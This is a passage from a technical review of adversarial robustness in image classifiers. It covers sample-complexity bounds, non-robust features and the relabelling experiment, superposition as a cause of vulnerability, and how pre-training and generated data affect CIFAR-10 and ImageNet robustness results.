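Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for the versions between these extremes:

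- **Room for the attacker.** A pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so saturated images leave a much smaller volume of allowed changes. But letting the attacker go outside the valid range made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy went from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images and from 79.7% to 79.4% on the rounded ones.
- **Distance between classes.** Saturation moves images further apart, and robustness did tend to rise with that distance. To separate the two, Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of rounded and original MNIST until the distance between classes matched that of MNIST smoothed at width 5. Accuracy under attack was still 98.5% and 94.9%, compared with 89.6% for the smoothed digits.

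Neither explanation is enough by itself. The second result also shows that the average distance between classes, which is easy to measure, is a poor substitute for the separation in Pal and colleagues' theorem. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, reports that researchers have no standard way to measure separation on real datasets.

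Robust accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of how well the same training method will do on another, even if the labels are the same. Changing the brightness of CIFAR-10 images as a camera might, with a gamma correction, barely affected clean accuracy but changed robust accuracy considerably. A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy and adversarial training reached 65.3% robust accuracy. On a version that kept only the outlines, the figures were 88.3% and 86.6%.

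### How many examples robust learning needs

The distribution also determines how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a case in which a robust classifier exists and a single example is enough for an accurate one, but learning the robust one takes many more. Their model has two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and inputs

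$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma\xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I_d), \qquad \lVert\theta^*\rVert_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the centre of the positive class, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a small constant. Each coordinate of the centre has a typical size of 1, while the noise in each coordinate may be much larger.

A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x$ and predicts the label from its sign. If the centre $\theta^*$ were known, setting $w = \theta^*$ would give the correct label a margin of about $d$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce this margin by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$, which here is no more than $\varepsilon d$. Attacks with $\varepsilon \le 1/4$ nearly always fail.

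A learner has to estimate the centre, and from one example it can use $w = yx$, which is the centre plus noise. The noise in $w$ is independent of the noise in a new input, so their products mostly cancel across coordinates, and the classifier is at least 99% accurate with high probability. But an attacker can use the sign of each coordinate of $w$ to choose changes whose effects add up. Each coordinate of $w$ contains noise of size about $\sigma$, so this attack reduces the lead by roughly $\varepsilon d \sigma$, which exceeds $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sigma$.

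Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each coordinate to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack then fails once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is small, which requires $n$ to be of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better at this noise level when the centre is random. For budgets between $\frac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$, the number of examples needed satisfies

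$$\frac{c_1}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the expected error under attack is almost one half, no better than always giving the same answer. The formula does not give an actual number of photographs, since the constants are unspecified and photographs aren't Gaussian. It does show how the requirement grows. Going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by 49 and the number of examples by about 7.

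Changing the distribution can remove the need for extra training examples. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough to train an accurate classifier. Linear classifiers again need many more to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues also found that a rounding step greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness.

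CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a large network adversarially, it classified the training images almost perfectly under attack, but classified only 47% of the test images correctly. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On MNIST the gap between training and test images was small. Ding and colleagues later found that robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 variants was still rising when they used the full training set, whereas on MNIST it levelled off at about 27,000 images. Rounding did not remove this difference, so pixel values only partly determine how many training examples are needed.

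### The cost that more data cannot remove

A shortage of examples and an unfavourable geometry both lower robust accuracy, but only the first goes away with more data. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, separated the two for problems with two labels. They compare a classifier's error under attack with the lowest possible error without an attack, and call the difference $\mathcal{E}_r$, where $r$ is the $\ell_2$ budget. Let $\mathcal{E}_0$ be the same difference with no attack, and let $B_r$ be the probability that an input lies within $r$ of a point with a different answer. For every classifier and every distribution,

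$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathcal{E}_0 + B_r) \le \mathcal{E}_r \le \mathcal{E}_0 + B_r$$

Ding and colleagues' two versions of the cube differ only in the quantity that corresponds to $B_r$. It is 6.3% when the label is determined by one pixel and nearly 100% when it is determined by the sum of the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out how small $\mathcal{E}_r$ can be in the worst case. The answer depends on how smoothly the probability of each label changes across the input space, measured by $\beta$, and on how few inputs are close to a coin toss between the labels, measured by $\alpha$. If the smoothness is the same in all directions and $\alpha\beta < 1$, the best achievable rate with $n$ training examples is, up to constant factors,

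$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$$

The first term shrinks as the training set grows, but the second does not contain $n$ and remains even if the distribution is known exactly. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the second term is $r^{3/4}$, so cutting the attacker's budget to a sixteenth cuts the unavoidable extra error to an eighth. If the smoothness varies by direction, the second term depends only on the roughest direction. Greater smoothness in other directions makes the classifier easier to learn but does not reduce this term.

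The theory also implies a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. A rough boundary that follows every small change in the most probable label is best for unaltered inputs, but it leaves more of them close to inputs that the classifier labels differently. Over a range of budgets, no method can learn at the best possible rate for both. The conflict is mild in Zhang and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where requiring the best rate for clean accuracy raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$, or about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants.

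These rates assume that the inputs cover the whole cube with a density between two fixed positive limits. Photographs do not satisfy this assumption or the one made by Shafahi and colleagues, so the size of the unavoidable effect for real images is unknown.

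## Predictive but fragile patterns in the training data

Photographs of different classes seem to lie far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, but ordinary training does not find one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that this is because images contain faint patterns that predict the label in both training and new images but can be reversed by a small change. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, so the network learns the fragile ones too.

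### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

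It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation is still at least $\gamma$ after the attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. The attacker can make the feature's correlation with the label negative, so a network that relies on the feature does worse under attack than one that ignores it.

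A linear pattern is more fragile the less the data vary along its direction. Let $u$ be a unit vector in image space, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the data along it. The rescaled feature is $u \cdot x/\sigma$, up to a constant, and an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift it by up to $\varepsilon/\sigma$. If the feature's correlation with the label is $\rho$ on unaltered images, it falls to $\rho - \varepsilon/\sigma$ under attack. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a direction with $\sigma = 2$ keeps a correlation of 0.35, while one with $\sigma = 0.2$ drops to −1.9. Both predict the label equally well on unaltered images, so ordinary training has no basis for favouring the robust one.

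Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two normally distributed classes and an attacker who is penalized for larger changes. For a given total variance, the attack increases the loss least when the data vary equally in every direction. They also showed that adversarial training makes the classifier overestimate how much the data vary in directions where they vary little, so it relies less on those directions.

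### The relabelling experiment

To test whether fragile patterns are enough to classify ordinary images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those patterns matched the labels:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target label.
3. They attacked the image with 100 steps of targeted PGD, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make the network give the target label.
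4. They stored the altered image with the target label as its new label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone, without adversarial training.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, the researchers drew the target label at random. In the other, they always used the next label in the list, so every cat was labeled *deer* and every deer *dog*. A person looking at the altered images would still see the original animals and think the labels were wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

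| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random version shows that these perturbations are informative. Random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so if the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be no better than chance, about 10%.

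However, the information could come from robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then shifts it slightly towards the image's new label, which restores a weak correlation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with ten features provably robust to small changes. A linear classifier trained on the random version using only those features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features could account for a good part of the result.

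The fixed version rules out this explanation. A cat relabelled *dog* would still have a value of 0.9 on the feature above, so a network that relied on that feature would learn to call cats dogs. Robust features therefore lower the test accuracy. Goh's linear classifier scored only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the fixed version. The 43.7% must come mostly from non-robust features, and the new network learned them even though robust features in the same images also predicted the training labels.

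A control experiment supports this conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues also made the fixed-target images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on fragile patterns. A new network trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next label in the list for 65.5%. A network trained on images made with the ordinary network gave the next label for only 16.2%.

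Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which one network acquires what another has learned by training on its predictions. He trained a network briefly, used it to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also trained a new digit classifier to 91% accuracy using only clothing images labelled by another digit classifier.

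These results show that a network can learn from another network's mistakes without any perturbation, but they don't undermine the relabelling experiment. In Wallace's experiments, the first network's mistakes determined the labels, so the labels held information about what it had learned. Ilyas and colleagues chose their labels without looking at the network's answers, so the information had to be in the perturbations. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the term "distillation", but point out that copying the first network's features would not help on new images unless those features were useful.

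### Quirks of a single network

The relabelling experiment shows that standard attacks exploit useful features, but other adversarial examples may exploit flaws that belong to one network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to construct these. He trained ten more networks on the same data as the target network $f$ and minimised

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

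The attack is designed to make $f$ predict the target label $t$ while the other ten networks still predict the true label $y$. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, it fooled $f$ 98.6% of the time, almost as often as PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with images from this attack, the new network learned almost nothing about the real classes from the perturbations. It classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% with PGD images.

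A second example from Nakkiran has no fragile pattern in the data. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so its vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, as in the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues.

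Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because every dataset with a useful robust feature also has non-robust ones. For any robust feature, one can construct another that has the same values on all real data but different values just outside that data. The second feature is equally useful, but an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition is broader than they meant. Their experiment is stricter, because in the fixed-target version such a constructed feature would lead the new network to learn the wrong labels.

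The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's flaws would not remove these. The remaining question is how many come from useful features and how many from flaws.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, proposed a way to tell them apart. For each network under attack, they trained four copies with the same design and data but different random starting weights. If an attack reverses a pattern in the data, the copies should have learned that pattern too, and their answers should change. If it exploits a quirk of one network, which the paper calls an adversarial bug, the copies should hardly react. The score is

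$$\frac{\text{change in the copies' average output caused by the attack}}{\text{typical difference between ordinary images with the two labels}}$$

where both quantities are Jensen–Shannon distances, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score near 1 means that, to the copies, the altered image differs from the original as much as a real member of the other class does. A score near 0 indicates a quirk. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with scores below 0.1.

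| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Quirks account for most successful attacks at the smallest budget, and PGD switches to data features once the budget is large enough to reverse those features. Quirks account for a higher share of successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, but there were far fewer successes. At 5/255 it still classified 78.8% of images correctly, against 0.7% for the ordinary network, so the higher share does not mean that adversarial training creates quirks. Quirks are still present in an ordinary network at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found them almost every time, so PGD must find data features more easily than quirks at that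 budget.

Two further tests suggest the score measures a real difference. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to two sets of adversarial images. PGD images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the true label.

The other test used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of quirks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average $\ell_2$ change needed to reverse data features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method seems to reduce quirks but leave fragile features unchanged.

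The score depends on the copies learning the same things from the data. It would probably count a flaw caused by wrong training labels as a data feature, because all the copies train on the same wrong labels. It would also miss a real pattern that only one network learned. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably form a continuum.

### Removing fragile patterns from the data

If fragile patterns in the data cause vulnerability, removing them should make ordinarily trained classifiers more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until the network's internal features for it matched those for the training image. The altered image kept the patterns that the network used, while any other patterns came from the unrelated starting image. Ordinary training on the altered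 images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

The training data alone can therefore make a network more robust, but training on filtered data lost most of the benefit of adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, where filtered data gave 2.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 61.6%. Quirks did not explain the gap, since more than 90% of the successful attacks scored above 0.1. The network had learned fragile features again from the filtered images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that usually occur together with larger, robust ones. If so, this could happen because a filter that keeps the large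 patterns also keeps many of the small ones.

### Superposition

Fragile patterns explain what an attacker can exploit, but not how a network turns a small change in pixels into a large change in its scores. One possible mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer that outputs $d$ numbers has room for $d$ features at right angles to one another. Since most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's output is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

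$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference, which stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the direction of each change so that they all push feature $j$ the same way, much as an attack on averaged features uses every cluster centre.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. Suppose $M$ features are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, and the attacker can change the strength of each one separately. The squared overlaps between feature $j$ and all $M$ features, itself included, add up to $M/d$, so a change of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ can shift the reading of feature $j$ by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{M/d}$. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the attack is about 3.2 times as effective as it would be without superposition.

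### Superposition in toy models

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task for which they could calculate the best attack. The input consists of $k$ blocks of numbers, and the correct label is the block with the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and gives label $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. To change the answer from $a$ to $b$, the attacker has to raise the score of $b$ relative to that of $a$. A change $\delta$ raises it by

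$$(w_b - w_a) \cdot W\delta = \delta \cdot W^\top (w_b - w_a)$$

For a given $\ell_2$ size, this is largest when $\delta$ points along $W^\top(w_b - w_a)$. If the network stores an input number in direction $v$, the best attack changes that number in proportion to $v \cdot (w_b - w_a)$.

Suppose the network stores class 1 in direction $(1,0)$ and class 2 in direction $(0,1)$, and uses the same directions to compute their scores. An attack from class 1 to class 2 uses the difference $(-1,1)$. If class 3 lies at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, its dot product with this difference is 0, so the attack does not change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 lies at $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the dot product is $-\sqrt{2}$, so the attack changes the inputs for class 3 more than those for class 1 or class 2. Such a perturbation looks arbitrary to anyone who does not know how the classes are arranged. The attacks that PGD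 found closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction.

Correlations in the training data determine the arrangement. Two features interfere only when both are active, so training tends to place features that often occur together where they disturb each other least. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data:

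- With independent inputs, the arrangement varied from network to network, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- With inputs that occurred in pairs, the two members of a pair ended up at right angles but the rest of the arrangement varied. Transfer rose to 33%.
- With classes in a cycle, where neighbours often occurred together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

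Robust accuracy fell steeply as the number of classes rose relative to the number of dimensions. The table shows robust accuracy for $k$ classes in $m$ dimensions, at a budget of 0.2.

| Dimensions | $k/m = 1$ | $k/m = 2$ | $k/m = 3$ | $k/m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m = 2$ | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| $m = 5$ | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of labels also increases from left to right along each row, but it cannot be the main cause of the drop in robust accuracy, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer.

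Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a different toy model, which compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. Making the features rarer led the network to store more of them. Its vulnerability generally rose as a result, though it fell when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the networks they compared for overlap between different features, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training.

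### Superposition in image classifiers

The evidence from real networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and narrowed the last layer before the class scores to $m$ numbers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Across CIFAR-10 attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89 when $m$ was 2 and 0.16 when $m$ was 10.

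Superposition in that layer therefore affects the form of an attack, but it did not make the networks easier to attack. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy was 57.6% and 89.1%. The attack success rate was thus about 80% in the narrow network and 85% in the wide one, the opposite of the trend in the toy model. With ten dimensions, the last layer can represent the ten classes without overlap, so most of the vulnerability must come from elsewhere. The source could be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control.

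Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images perturbed with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary images did. But adversarial training changes much more than superposition. If it makes a network discard fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues claim, the network has fewer features to store, and its layers' outputs become easier to rebuild whether or not interference caused the vulnerability.

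### Where the two explanations differ

Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. If this overlap, called superposition, is the main cause of vulnerability, a network wide enough to store every feature at right angles to the others should resist attack. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, that network should remain vulnerable. The transformer results fit the second prediction, but a fair test would have to remove overlap from every layer.

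The explanations also differ on what a perturbation contains. A non-robust feature of *deer* is a pattern that occurs in ordinary pictures of deer, so a network can learn about deer from it. An attack on superposition activates a combination of features that ordinary images almost never contain. The relabelling experiment supports the non-robust features explanation on this point. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the combinations consist of useful features, which would let a new network learn from them too, but they did not test this. One could test it by running the relabelling experiment on a toy model in which interference is the only weakness.

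Transfer is less reliable for telling the explanations apart than for telling data features from quirks. All the toy networks learned the same task, but the share of attacks that transferred ranged from 5% to 98% depending on how the inputs were correlated. By Crawford and colleagues' test, the same kind of interference would look like a quirk when the inputs are independent and like a data feature when they are strongly correlated.

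If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, the labels matter because they determine which features are useful. After cat and dog are merged into *pet*, a fragile pattern that only separates those two no longer helps predict the label. Under superposition, the number of labels matters relative to the width of the network. A ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, so the class directions must overlap, and widening that layer should offset some of the harm from extra labels. Under the non-robust features explanation, widening it would make no difference as long as the same fragile patterns still predicted the labels.

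## Narrow and broad training sets compared

One training set can be broader than another by having more images, more varied images or more labels. These usually increase together. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training photographs as CIFAR-10, 100 times as many labels, and many more kinds of object and scene. When a classifier trained on a broad set is more robust or less robust than one trained on a narrow set, it is therefore often unclear which kind of breadth is responsible. The table lists what changes in the main comparisons.

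| Comparison | More images | More variety | More labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against photographs, ten labels each | No | Yes | No |
| Training on ImageNet before CIFAR | Yes | Yes | In the first round only |
| Adding computer-generated images to CIFAR | Yes | Slightly | No |
| ImageNet classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images | Yes | Yes | In some cases |

### Digits and photographs with ten labels each

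MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten labels and similar numbers of training images, but handwritten digits vary much less than photographs. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) compared networks trained on each dataset. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that the same network designs would work on both datasets. For each dataset, they trained 20 copies each of three designs: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-50 and a network with a single hidden layer. Every copy trained on digits had a counterpart trained on photographs, with the same random starting weights and training settings. They used no adversarial training.

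The networks were much more accurate on digits to begin with, so Kunhardt and colleagues measured the share of that accuracy that survived attack, averaged over a range of budgets. If $f(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest budget tested, the measure is

$$R = \frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

$R$ is 1 if the attacks have no effect and close to 0 if even tiny changes fool the network. A network whose accuracy falls linearly to zero at $\varepsilon_1$ has an $R$ of 0.5, whether its accuracy starts at 99% or 80%. Comparing $R$ across datasets would be misleading if they had different numbers of labels, because random guessing is right half the time with two labels and a tenth of the time with ten. Kunhardt and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of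 up to 0.3.

They also separated the effect of the images from the effect of the task. They averaged a random digit with a random photograph, pixel by pixel, and trained some networks to name the digit in the combined image and others to name the object. They kept changing the pairs, so the digit gave no information about the object. The table shows the average $R$ after full training.

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | One hidden layer |
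|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Photographs | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fused images, name the digit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fused images, name the object | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are the best-controlled comparison because both use ten labels and images from the same distribution. The networks that named digits were still several times as robust. The choice of labels therefore affects robustness even when the number of labels stays the same, because it determines which patterns in the image the network has to use.

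Kunhardt and colleagues also concluded that the images have an effect of their own, since $R$ was lower for fused images than for the originals. This evidence is weaker because averaging two pictures halves the contrast of each. A network that tolerates a certain change to an ordinary digit should therefore tolerate only about half that change to a fused one, which could lower $R$ by up to half. For digits, $R$ did fall by about half in both designs, so lower contrast may explain the whole drop.

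The fast gradient sign method is a weak attack, and a stronger one would lower all these figures. It would probably not change which dataset yields the more robust classifiers, since Ding and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also did far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks on MNIST were allowed larger perturbations.

A first round of ordinary training on the other dataset made little difference. ResNet-50 had an $R$ of 0.57 on digits with or without earlier training on photographs. On photographs, earlier training on digits lowered its $R$ from 0.14 to 0.11. For the other two designs, $R$ also changed only slightly, in either direction.

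### Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet

Pre-training, a first round of training on a broad dataset, can help much more if it is adversarial. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five passes through the data, and tested the network against a 20-step PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

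| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR only | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, ImageNet then CIFAR | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 percentage points, reaching the best results at the time. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came almost entirely from resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 48% to 34%.

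Without pre-training, the CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on its training images but not on most of the test images. Schmidt and colleagues found the same failure to generalise. Training on more images reduces this problem, and the extra images apparently don't need to show the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data, a smaller network lost only 1.04 percentage points of robust accuracy.

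The features learned from ImageNet were already useful on CIFAR. Hendrycks and colleagues froze every layer of the pre-trained network except the last, which they trained adversarially on the new labels. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than training an entire network from scratch did.

Neither pre-training without attacks nor pre-training with targeted attacks gave substantial robustness. With a thousand labels, the target of an attack is seldom the nearest wrong label, so training on targeted attacks probably prepares the network for attacks that are easier to resist than those in the test.

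The experiment does not separate the three kinds of breadth, because ImageNet adds images, variety and labels at once. One could isolate the effect of the labels by merging the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones before the first round of training. The experiment does show that a training set with many labels need not produce a fragile classifier. The extra labels disappear with the old final layer, so an attacker cannot use them as wrong answers.

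These results are now far behind the best. Under AutoAttack, the two pre-trained networks score 54.9% and 28.4%, lower than in the original tests. In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the CIFAR-10 network 60th out of 99.

### Generated training images

Most of the progress since then has come with much larger training sets, often made by generative models, which learn to produce new images that resemble the original training images. A generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 adds many images but little variety and no new labels. RobustBench does not count these images as extra data.

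The table lists RobustBench entries for one large convolutional network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Every entry uses a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Added training images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| 1 million generated | 88.5% | 64.2% | 63.6% | 34.6% |
| Real images from outside the dataset | 91.1% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 36.9% |
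| 50 million generated, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

From the first row to the last, robust accuracy rises by about 13 points on both datasets. The training methods also improved between these entries, so not all of the gain comes from the images.

Part of the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. If the attack success rate had stayed at its level in the first row, robust accuracy would still have risen by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 on CIFAR-100, where 7 points is more than half of the total gain. The attack success rate also fell, from 33% to 24% on CIFAR-10 and from 51% to 43% on CIFAR-100.

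Better generated images can improve robustness more than a larger number of them. A smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, reached 63.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 million images from an older generator and 67.3% with 20 million from a newer one. The training methods differ here too, but the scaling laws that Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) fitted to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks support the same conclusion. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that they found robust accuracy rises with both model size and the amount of generated data. Better images make the training more efficient, while poor ones limit what further scaling can achieve. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, trained with 300 million generated images, now leads the CIFAR-10 list. Their fitted trend is the one that levels off near 90%.

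### The current best results

The best robust accuracies are lower than those Bunzel gives for the same benchmark, because stronger attacks have since lowered some of those figures. RobustBench ranks each model by the lowest accuracy that any reliable attack, not just AutoAttack, has produced.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
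| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% (Bunzel's figure) |

The $\ell_2$ result comes from the model list that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with *RobustBench*, the software behind the leaderboard.

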